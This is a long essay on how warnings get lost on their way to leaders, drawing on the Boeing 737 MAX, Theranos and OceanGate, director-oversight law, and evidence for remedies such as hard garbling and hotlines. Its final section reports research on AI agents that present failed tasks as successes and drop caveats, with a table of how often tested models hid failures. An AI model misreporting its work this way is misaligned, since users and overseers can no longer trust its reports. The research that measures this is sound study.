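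Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 of the planes, a discount of at least $1 million on each if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Notes of a 2013 meeting show that employees were concerned that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact," so they planned to describe it as an addition to an older system.

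The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. One of them agreed to that plan, and others knew about later warnings:

| When | Warning | Who at Boeing knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Engineers, test pilots and, eventually, at least four authorized representatives | Nobody appears to have told the FAA, whose guidance assumed a response within four seconds |
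| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorized representative raised concerns about false sensor readings | Colleagues, including test pilots | They discounted the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | An alert that should tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagree did not work on most MAX planes | Staff dealing with the software and an authorized representative | They put off the repair until 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines before the first crash |

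Ines's warning grew vaguer at every step, but the test pilot's 10-second result stayed intact. At least six internal documents recorded it between 2015 and 2018. Boeing had no legal duty to send them to the FAA, so the people who read them could stay silent without breaking a rule. Boeing's silence about the faulty alert is harder to excuse. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018, a year after learning of the fault, it gave Lion Air a manual that explained how the alert was meant to work.

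After the 2016 test flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," but added that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the plane badly out of balance. Like the GM engineers who thought a stalling car was an inconvenience, the colleague described the danger fairly well but misclassified it.

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved a change in March 2016 that let MCAS act more strongly at low speeds. He told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known at the time that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to react. He had relied on the program's engineers, who did not formally report to him, though he said that in another sense "all of them worked for me."

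Hours after that approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change. In November, Forkner texted a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. He did not correct what he had told them. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year, after his lawyers argued that he had been writing about a faulty simulator.

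Boeing also surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure," and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA had a similar problem. In a draft survey from 2020, 49% of responding staff in its aviation safety branch believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason people didn't report them.

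### A warning that nobody softened

Edward Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On June 9, 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. He wrote that the workforce was exhausted, that employees were bypassing established procedures to keep to the schedule, and that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside. He recommended pausing the production line and said he was now hesitant about "putting my family on a Boeing airplane."

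Pierson had avoided nearly everything that weakens a warning. He was blunt, gave reasons and a solution, and wrote to the most senior person at the plant. Campbell answered the next morning that quality came before schedule and that he was trying to give people time off. When they finally met five weeks later, Pierson told Campbell that the military would stop work in such conditions. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson took early retirement in August.

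Stopping the line might not have prevented either crash, because Pierson was worried about the quality of factory work and the main danger in MCAS was its design. But his case shows that an executive can understand a warning, agree with much of it and still not take the recommended action. Pierson later testified that he also wrote to Boeing's chief executive and its directors between the two crashes.

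### What the directors heard

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors, and a Delaware judge examined the board's part (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). In setting out the case, the judge had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true. The allegations are not findings after a trial, but the shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 company documents to support them.

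Before the first crash, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. Employees could take concerns to an internal safety review board, but that body had no link to the directors. One director who retired in 2011 said the board "doesn't have any tools" to oversee safety. The board approved the MAX in August 2011, and three people at the meeting said no director asked how larger engines would affect safety.

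Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018. The FAA soon estimated that if Boeing left the MCAS software unchanged, it would cause a fatal crash in the existing MAX fleet every two to three years on average. Boeing also concluded from its own analysis that the risk was unacceptable. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of another crash within four months would be about 11% to 15%. New instructions to pilots were supposed to lower that risk until Boeing could change the software.

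Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, gave the directors a more comforting account. He first wrote to them a week after the crash, saying that the fleet was safe and leaving out MCAS. On November 12, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system from airlines and pilots. A director sent Muilenburg a summary of the news, and he told the board that the article was false. On November 23 he held an optional telephone call for directors, and nobody kept minutes. His notes for the call explained MCAS but described the planned software change as a "further safety enhancement."

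In December, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and five more for eight items that included delays in delivering the MAX. On February 25, 2019, thirteen days before the second crash, it recorded a decision to put off any investigation of its own.

Zurn called management's reports to the board "one-sided at best and false at worst." Most of the evidence concerns what "management" knew, so it is less clear how much of this Muilenburg himself understood in November. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a federal charge that he had misled investors about the plane's safety, which he neither admitted nor denied. The record is clearer on what Boeing told its regulator in 2019. Muilenburg and the general counsel knew about Forkner's texts early that year. Boeing gave them to prosecutors in February, but the FAA did not get them until October.

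The directors can't put all the blame on Muilenburg, the chief executive. They could learn from the news that a new plane had crashed, and a newspaper had described the system that investigators later blamed. They had two conflicting accounts and accepted his without testing it.

Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins, a Boeing director, proposed devoting an entire board meeting to quality. At Medtronic, a medical device company, he had opened every board meeting with product quality and safety, before financial results. At its next regular meeting, Boeing's board spent about two and a quarter hours on the MAX. In August 2019 the board created a permanent safety committee, and soon afterwards employees' safety complaints had a route to the directors for the first time.

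### The missing bolts

Even after these changes, it was unclear whether employees would use the new routes. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in February 2024 found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Employees it interviewed doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

By then Boeing had suffered another accident. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737-9 at about 15,000 feet, injuring several people. To repair an earlier defect, workers had removed the bolts that held the plug. They did not put them back, and nobody recorded the removal (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). In its 2025 report, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing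 to train, guide and supervise its workers properly, and criticized the FAA's oversight.

The directors had received reports about suppliers' problems, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. These concerns were real, but they described the factory in general. A record that bolts had been removed would have shown the next inspector exactly where to look. Without one, even the most honest managers could not have passed that fact upward.

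The accident also reopened the criminal case. It happened two days before Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, and the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms in December 2024. Under a 2025 agreement, Boeing avoided a conviction by committing more than $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and safety improvements. The judge criticized this agreement but dismissed the charge in November of that year, and victims' families appealed.

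### When the chief executive is the source: Theranos

How much Boeing's chief executive knew is debatable, but a jury found that Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos had deliberately deceived investors. It acquitted her of defrauding patients. Theranos claimed that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Theranos's own analyzer could perform only a small number of these tests, and that the company ran most tests on modified machines from other manufacturers. The SEC also alleged that Holmes had told investors to expect revenue of more than $100 million in 2014, when the company took in little more than $100,000. An appeals court upheld her convictions in February 2025.

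Holmes already had the information. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, testified that he had warned her before the tests went on sale in 2013 that they weren't ready. Better reporting from the laboratory to the chief executive would therefore have achieved little. The directors, investors and regulators still needed to know, but she controlled most of what they saw.

In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou describes how Theranos discouraged engineers and chemists working on the same device from talking to each other, and let few people into the room with the company's own analyzers. Besides preventing leaks, such secrecy can keep employees from recognizing a shared problem. Suppose five chemists each work on one blood test, and all five tests give erratic results. Unless they can compare notes, each may think that hers is the one difficult test, rather than conclude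 that the machine doesn't work.

Confidentiality agreements also made it risky for former employees to talk. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, was the grandson of a board member, the former secretary of state George Shultz. In 2014 he wrote to Holmes about failed quality checks, and he resigned after the company's president, Sunny Balwani, sent him a scornful reply. He and a colleague, Erika Cheung, told his grandfather what they had seen, but George Shultz believed Holmes. Lawyers for Theranos later threatened Tyler Shultz and Cheung with legal action. Cheung wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in 2015, and its inspectors found problems that put patients at risk.

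The Theranos board included George Shultz, Henry Kissinger and James Mattis, a retired general. Two directors were physicians, but none specialized in laboratory testing. Mattis testified that he had not known Theranos was testing patients' blood on other manufacturers' machines. A director with laboratory experience might have asked to watch one blood sample being tested from beginning to end.

The board would have needed the will to act as well as expertise. Carreyrou reports that in 2008, two executives told a director that the company's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked the directors out of it at the meeting and then got rid of both executives. She later acquired voting control of the company, which made it even harder for the directors to remove her.

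OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, and its chief executive, Stockton Rush, rejected the warnings he received. David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, objected to the safety of the *Titan* submersible in 2018. OceanGate dismissed and later sued him. The submersible imploded in June 2023, killing five people, including Rush, who was piloting it. The US Coast Guard's 2025 report found that the company had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. Rush presumably believed his own assurances, since he dived in the *Titan* himself, but his sincerity made little practical difference to employees who had such concerns.

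### What the law asks of directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have defined how hard directors must try to find out about such things. The directors' duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information, and they must not knowingly ignore the warnings they get from it.

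Shareholders seldom win these cases because they have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in Caremark called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Any money recovered goes to the company, because the company is legally the party its directors harmed.

The suit against GM's directors over the ignition switch shows how little the law can require. GM's board had a system for reporting risks, but news of the switch didn't reach the directors for about a decade. A court still dismissed the suit in 2015 because the board had such a system. The shareholders' real complaint was that it should have been better, which didn't show that the directors had made no effort to have one.

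The Delaware Supreme Court required more of directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice cream maker whose products spread listeria and killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Managers had received alarming reports but gave the directors mainly good news. The court held that directors must try especially hard to monitor whatever is "mission critical," which for an ice cream company means food safety. According to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, courts later applied the same reasoning to a drug company's compliance with FDA rules and an auto parts company's financial reporting.

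Zurn found almost every item on that list at Boeing. The company argued that its board had monitored the FAA's certification of the MAX, but she answered that the directors had done so to track schedules and revenue. She also ruled that even if they had a reporting system, they had ignored the first crash. She therefore let the suit go ahead, and Boeing's directors settled it for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. *Boeing* (2021), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, placed the ruling in a series of cases in which product-safety disasters had exposed outside directors to personal liability.

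These rulings mostly concern directors who did not hear about problems. In a 2023 decision on claims against McDonald's former head of human resources, who was accused of ignoring widespread sexual harassment, the court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, mainly within their own area. An officer who learns of a serious problem must deal with it or report it upward. Two years earlier, Zurn had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to bring those claims itself, so she did not have to decide whether officers owed the duty. Even now, the duty can be enforced only if someone discovers what the officer kept quiet.

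### Better informed or only better documented

Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors over the door plug. On August 13, 2026, the judge who had let the earlier suit proceed dismissed this one. As Larkin and colleagues report, the shareholders had filled 95 pages with routine reports and presentations to the board, which they treated as ignored warnings. The judge took the same documents as evidence that the directors were doing their job. She warned against turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." She also noted that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality, and that some of the alleged warnings had nothing to do with the door plug.

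Her reasoning gives boards an incentive to ask for information. If every report could later count against them, directors would be safer with fewer reports, as some GM employees felt safer without notes. But a court that credits directors for trying to stay informed does not measure how well informed they became. A 300-page board paper would be good evidence of effort even if the crucial test result were on page 212, where directors could easily miss it.

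The rules of evidence also favor directors who document their oversight. Shareholders can demand a company's records before they sue, and Zurn held that if helpful information is missing from the records Boeing produced, a court may reasonably infer that it doesn't exist. A director may learn more by questioning an engineer closely over lunch than by sitting through an hour of slides, but only the slides leave a record. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) reminded directors to document their oversight in a form they could give to shareholders, and suggested that in litigation this might matter even more than the oversight itself.

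Putting candid views in writing has its own risks. Zurn cited Collins's email proposing a meeting on quality as evidence that directors had known what they should have been doing all along. The email was probably the most useful message any director sent that month, but a cautious lawyer might now advise a director to make the same suggestion by telephone.

Even so, the law probably makes some boards better informed. A company with no safety committee, no regular safety reports and no route for complaints has a strong reason to create them, and directors who see safety figures every quarter can at least ask why the figures have changed. The effect should be greatest where executives are willing to volunteer information to the board, and smallest at a company like Theranos, where the chief executive decides what goes into the reports. The McDonald's ruling gives subordinates at such a company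 a legal reason to bypass the chief executive, but they still have to find a director who will believe them.

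## What gets bad news to the top: remedies and the evidence for them

A legal duty to report bad news does little to reassure an employee who expects to suffer for reporting it. Organizations have tried many other remedies, but each can help only if it addresses the point where warnings are getting lost. A hotline, for example, would have done little for Edward Pierson, because he had already stated his concerns plainly to the head of Boeing's 737 program.

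### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA's analysts may call the sender for details, but they remove names and other identifying facts before sharing what they learn.

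The FAA also offers limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA hears about the violation from someone else. The offer does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the past five years. So, unlike Ines, a pilot who has made an honest mistake is safer reporting it than keeping quiet.

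NASA has received more than two million reports, and flying has become far safer since 1976. But aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a hazard is. If twice as many pilots report a confusing runway sign, more pilots may be misreading it, or more may have heard of the program. A company that copies the scheme also needs an outside body to receive the reports, as NASA does, because employees who report to their employer are reporting to the people who decide on their promotions.

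### Six weeks of one-to-one meetings

Most research on psychological safety compares teams that already differ in many ways. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) instead describes an experiment that randomly divided about 1,000 teams at the drug maker Novartis and its Sandoz division into three groups. In autumn 2021, managers in two of the groups received emails asking them to meet one-on-one with each team member every week for six weeks.

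The emails came with a page of advice. In the "needs" group, the advice was to set daily work aside and ask what mattered to the employee, such as career plans or work-life balance. In the "tasks" group, it was to find and remove whatever was getting in the way of the employee's work. Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

Psychological safety in the needs group rose by 1.8 points more than in the control group, on a 100-point scale where the average team started at about 83. The teams that had felt least safe gained 4.4 points. The overall average rose by 0.8 points with the tasks advice, which could be due to chance, though the advice seemed to help teams in the middle third. Castro and colleagues suggest that managers of fearful teams should get to know people as individuals before turning to obstacles at work. In a revised 2025 abstract,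 they add that the meetings were particularly effective for junior leaders and in teams with more men than women.

Any gain is impressive for a few emails that managers were free to ignore. But the researchers measured safety within teams, by asking whether employees felt that their team valued different perspectives and that they could safely share feedback with colleagues. A survey about the whole company included a question closer to organizational silence, which was whether employees felt free to speak their mind without fear of negative consequences. The needs group gained only 0.2 points over the control group on that question. The margin of error was about two points either way, so the true gain could have been as large as the one within teams.

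The trial also did not measure whether people reported more problems. A manager who met Ines every week might well have heard about the three switches, but he would still have had to get them past the review committee.

### Hiding real complaints among false ones

Hard garbling is a survey method meant to protect employees even if their answers leak, which a promise of confidentiality can't do. The survey system records every "yes" as a "yes", but it also changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes" at random. A supervisor who sees a "yes" beside a worker's name therefore can't tell whether she complained.

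The company can still work out how many people did. If *t* is the share of workers who answered "yes" and *f* is the share of "no" answers that the system flips, then

observed share = *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

and therefore

*t* = (observed share − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

If the system flips 20% of non-complaints to complaints and 28% of recorded answers are complaints, the true complaint rate is 10%, because (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.10. Among 1,000 workers, 100 complained and the system flipped 180 of the other 900 answers, so 100 of the 280 recorded complaints, or 36%, are real.

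Suppose a worker would gain 5 from reporting her supervisor, in relief and in the hope of help. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her answer will leak, and she would lose 80 if he were certain she had complained. Her expected loss is 8, so she answers "no." Now suppose the system garbles answers by randomly recording some "no" answers as complaints. If a leaked complaint leaves him only 36% sure that she complained, and he retaliates in proportion to his certainty, her expected loss falls to 2.9 and she answers "yes." Answering "no" also becomes less safe, because the system might record it as a complaint.

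The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel developed the theory behind this. If a leader investigates a manager only when someone accuses him, the manager learns from any investigation that somebody talked, so he can threaten in advance to punish that person. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, they conclude that leaders who respond too readily to reports shut down communication. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, recommends getting people to complain first and increasing enforcement later, without making it any easier to infer who complained.

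In an older technique, randomized response, the respondent does the garbling herself. She rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. A frightened person can ignore the die and say "no," and if everyone does that, any "yes" becomes incriminating again. In the laboratory, Chassang and Zehnder (2024, *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*) found that hard garbling, in which the survey itself randomly changes some "no" answers to "yes," got more honest answers than direct questions, though randomized response also worked better than theory predicted.

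### The experiment in Bangladesh

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of hard garbling at a large Bangladeshi garment maker whose senior managers suspected they were hearing about only a fraction of the harassment in its factories. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers at two plants and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They questioned some workers directly and told the others that the system would record at least one in every five answers as "yes", so nobody who complained would be the only one.

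| Harassment by the supervisor | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Workers reporting it with hard garbling | Increase due to garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 13.5% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% | 271% |

The last column shows the effect of garbling alone. The shares beside it include workers who first had a friendly chat with the interviewer or who weren't asked for their supervisor's name. Neither measure had a clear effect on its own, and the chat may have made men less willing to report sexual harassment, perhaps because the interviewers were women.

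The percentages are large partly because few workers complained when asked directly. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, a later set of slides by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024), puts the increase at between four and five percentage points for each kind of harassment. The margin of error is wide, and for physical harassment the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from less than one point to about eight.

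The researchers reserved two of every ten consecutive answers for an automatic "yes" and kept count. If they had needed to guess how many answers the system had flipped, such similar increases on three different questions would look suspicious. Reserving a fixed number also made their estimates more precise. Suppose 2% of 1,000 workers have a complaint. If the system decides each flip separately, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, almost as much as the rate itself. If it reserves exactly 200 answers, the typical error is about 0.2 points. However, a fixed number protects workers less after a leak. If a supervisor knows that the system added one "yes" to his team of five and he sees two, he knows that somebody complained.

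Based on the answers, an estimated 40% of teams included at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, so the company could hardly dismiss every supervisor responsible. Only 8% of those teams had a second victim who came forward, so investigating only when two people complain would miss nearly all of these cases.

Garbled complaints can justify only mild action against an individual, because at the factory's rate of sexual harassment, garbling would generate about seven in ten recorded complaints at random. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that a company might send the accused supervisor to a training seminar or review him more thoroughly that year, but should investigate further before firing him.

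They also assumed that nobody made a false complaint. In the laboratory experiments, false accusations biased the results slightly but persistently. Over several years, workers might learn to use the survey against strict supervisors, and supervisors might threaten harsher punishment to make up for being less sure whom to punish. Boudreau et al. (2026), in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, registered a larger trial of a planned 5,377 workers to compare flip rates and learn which ones workers prefer.

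Hard garbling works only for questions somebody has thought to ask. A board could ask its engineers, "Do you know of a safety problem that your managers have not acted on?" If the formula showed that the true answer was yes for 10% of them, the directors would know that something was wrong, but not which product to stop selling.

### Hotlines and skip-level meetings

A hotline can carry details that a garbled survey leaves out. As the arithmetic of layers showed, even an unreliable second route helps if it is independent of the first. A 2019 European Union directive requires organizations with 50 or more staff to set up internal whistleblowing channels, according to the anti-corruption center U4.

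Companies that used their internal hotlines more had fewer legal problems, although executives may worry when the number of reports rises. Stubben and Welch (2020) found this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, after analyzing nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, they report that an increase in use of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average company to one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in total settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more reports to outside authorities.

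*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) concludes that many reports indicate managers who are trying to deal with trouble early, not necessarily many problems. That is plausible, since its measure of hotline use included how often managers opened reports as well as how many employees filed. But the findings are also compatible with the hotline having no effect, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. NAVEX sells hotline systems, so it has an interest in the explanation that hotlines reduce lawsuits.

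The reports that Stubben and Welch mention concern theft, harassment and financial manipulation. Ines, by contrast, had an odd test result, which an employee may not think to report to a whistleblowing hotline. A company that wants to hear engineering concerns has to ask for them specifically and have an engineer read them.

In a skip-level meeting, a senior leader talks to people two or more levels down without their managers in the room. Unlike a hotline, this lets the leader ask questions, such as what the last monthly report left out. But Detert and Treviño found that employees fear leaders several levels up more than their own boss. And if a manager finds out that his director learned of a problem the day after she had coffee with one of his employees, he can easily guess who told her. Meeting regularly with everybody makes the source harder to guess. The case for skip-level meetings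 rests mostly on reasoning and executives' experience, and is much weaker than the case for hotlines.

### Safety staff who can refuse

Safety specialists can understand a warning but lack the power to act on it. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for much of their money, and the FAA had Boeing employees check Boeing's designs on its behalf.

After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up a program called SUBSAFE. The Navy now certifies a submarine only if inspection and test records show that the hull and the systems that keep water out are sound. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that a separate group of engineers has accepted. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, which is where Thiokol's engineers had expected it to be on the evening before the Challenger launch.

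Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Early submarines were much more dangerous, so better engineering would have reduced the losses anyway. Even so, the record covers more than sixty years, and the Navy could not have hidden the loss of a submarine.

Engineers who are independent of a project may hear less about it, and they can block a good design with little consequence for themselves. They also need someone to tell them about problems. If Ines's email had reached an independent safety engineer as "minor open items", his right to stop the launch would have made no difference.

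### Making it somebody's job to object

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord. A team leader comes over at once, and if the two can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. The worker doesn't need to persuade anyone by email, and no manager can shorten her message. Toyota expects her to pull the cord as an ordinary part of the job, so it doesn't take courage.

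A right to stop the line works well when a fault is visible and a stop lasts only minutes. But Pierson wanted Boeing to pause a whole factory because the staff were exhausted, which nobody could have seen by looking at a single workstation. The right also means little if managers resent people for using it. The evidence for it comes mainly from the success of Toyota and its imitators, which changed much else at the same time.

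A pre-mortem makes objecting part of a meeting. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has failed badly, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularized the method, wanted people to be able to voice doubts without seeming disloyal. Because everyone is asked for a reason the project failed, a person who keeps quiet stands out.

In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington looked at the number and kind of reasons people gave for events such as an imaginary party that went badly. People who treated the outcome as certain gave fuller explanations, but with invented events there was no way to check whether the explanations were right. Advocates often say that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying its causes, a figure that goes back to these experiments.

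Some leaders appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan regardless of their own opinion of it. Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on this practice in 1990 and found that it led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. Sincere dissent seems to work better. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had groups hear the same position from a person who believed it or from one who was playing a part. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported a similar result in 2002 with managers and other employees: groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined than groups with an appointed critic to look only for information that supported their first choice.

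One reason may be that people can discount an appointed critic, since he was assigned to object and would have done so whatever the plan. He also can raise only the problems he knows about. An executive asked to argue against the heater launch could have brought up the price or the competition, but not the switches, which he had never heard of. A leader with an hour to hear dissent would do better to find someone who already thinks the plan is wrong. This takes more effort than appointing a colleague, and the leader may have to look several levels down the organization.

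### What happens after a report

An employee who hears nothing after reporting a problem can't tell whether managers solved it, rejected it or never read it. In 2006, Sue Evans and colleagues published a survey of 773 doctors and nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. About 60% of each group cited lack of feedback as an obstacle to reporting incidents, more than cited any other obstacle. People may find it easier to blame the hospital than to admit that they were busy or embarrassed. But the answer fits the research on employees who stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, and on those who speak up more after their ideas win support.

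Managers can respond to most reports if they keep track of them. Romney and colleagues followed 555 suggestions and concerns over four years, according to *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026), a proposal for a trial of AI listening tools. Supervisors treated warnings about problems as more urgent than other contributions, and they acted on 83% of urgent cases, compared with 71% on average. The organization had a formal process for collecting and following up on such reports, and the rates would probably be lower at a company without one.

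Visible responses can also expose the sender, as Chassang and Padró i Miquel pointed out. If a manager has to attend a training seminar three days after his team fills in a survey, he will infer that someone on the team complained about him. Leaders must therefore respond clearly enough to show that speaking up is worthwhile, but not so precisely that they reveal who spoke. NASA's aviation program handles this by publishing safety alerts and a monthly bulletin based on reports without names. A company could similarly announce every quarter what it had changed because of employees' warnings, without saying which team had raised them.

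### Whether listening pays

Using workers' input may be worth the money. In *Earnings Effects of Direct Worker Voice in Production* (2025), Dylan Nelson and Nathan Wilmers matched a survey of 30,000 American manufacturing plants to records of pay and performance. Plants that used workers' input had higher productivity and paid their workers more. On average, the productivity gains exceeded the extra labor costs, according to MIT Sloan. The comparison can't show that using workers' input caused the gains, because productive plants may have more time and money to seek it.

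A Finnish reform provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 1991, workers at firms with at least 150 employees gained a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared changes at firms the law covered with changes at firms it did not, and found that representation raised labor productivity but did not reduce quitting. Hirschman's theory suggests that people with more voice should leave less often.

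Both studies concern productivity, which depends on ordinary suggestions as well as warnings. Managers can raise a plant's productivity by using a worker's idea for faster machine changeovers and still never hear that a supervisor is falsifying inspection records.

### Ranking the evidence

The ranking below puts randomized trials first, and trials that counted actual disclosures ahead of those that asked people how they felt.

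| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard garbling | A randomized trial at one manufacturer, plus laboratory experiments | Reports of harassment |
| 2 | One-to-one meetings | A randomized trial at one large company | Feelings of safety within the team |
| 3 | Sincere or assigned dissent | Laboratory experiments | Quality of ideas and decisions |
| 4 | Worker representation | A change in Finnish law | Productivity |
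| 5 | Hotlines | Correlations across more than 1,000 companies | Lawsuits and settlements |
| 6 | Visible response | Surveys and company records | Stated reasons for not reporting, and action taken |
| 7 | Independent safety authority and confidential incident reporting | Decades of use without a comparison group | Accidents and number of reports |
| 8 | Pre-mortems, stop-the-line rights and skip-level meetings | Experiments on imaginary events, and practical experience | Reasons people gave, and company performance |

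A low-ranked remedy has an uncertain effect, which may still be large. Nobody could randomly assign half of a navy's submarines to sail without safety certification, but an independent authority that prevented one sinking would matter more than a gain of several points on a survey. Remedies for employees' fear also tend to rank higher because researchers can easily randomize emails and survey questions. They can less easily randomize which committee classifies a stuck switch or who may overrule a vice president, and several of the warnings in the Challenger, GM and Boeing cases failed at the stage where such decisions are made.

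## AI inside the reporting chain: where it hides or loses bad news

An AI system could now do most of the jobs in Ines's reporting chain. It could analyze the weekend test, write to her manager about the results, fit nine projects on one slide and condense thirty slides for the chief executive. In tests from 2025 and 2026, AI systems often presented failed work as successful, dropped caveats from summaries and ignored objections from other AI systems, even though they have no promotion to lose. How often they did these things depended heavily on the model and the task.

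### Failed tasks and successful reports

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file reader or a web browser, and then reports the result. The user usually reads only the report. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took up the idea of employees who mislead their superiors and named the equivalent in AI agentic upward deception. By their definition, it occurs when

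Φ(report) > Φ(record of actions)

Φ is 1 if the task looks like a success and 0 if it looks like a failure. The inequality therefore holds only when the report describes a success and the record shows a failure. Tomas's green report on a payroll system that could not pay the drivers would meet this definition. The definition does not require intent, so an agent that mistakes a failure for a success also counts as deceptive.

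Guo and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They prepared 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and made sure that no agent could complete them as asked. They did not encourage the agents to lie.

| What went wrong | Average share of reports that hid it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No tool could open the file | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
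| The file lacked the necessary information | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similar one instead | 54% | 2.5% to 90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The file did not exist online | 61% | 0% to 82.5% |

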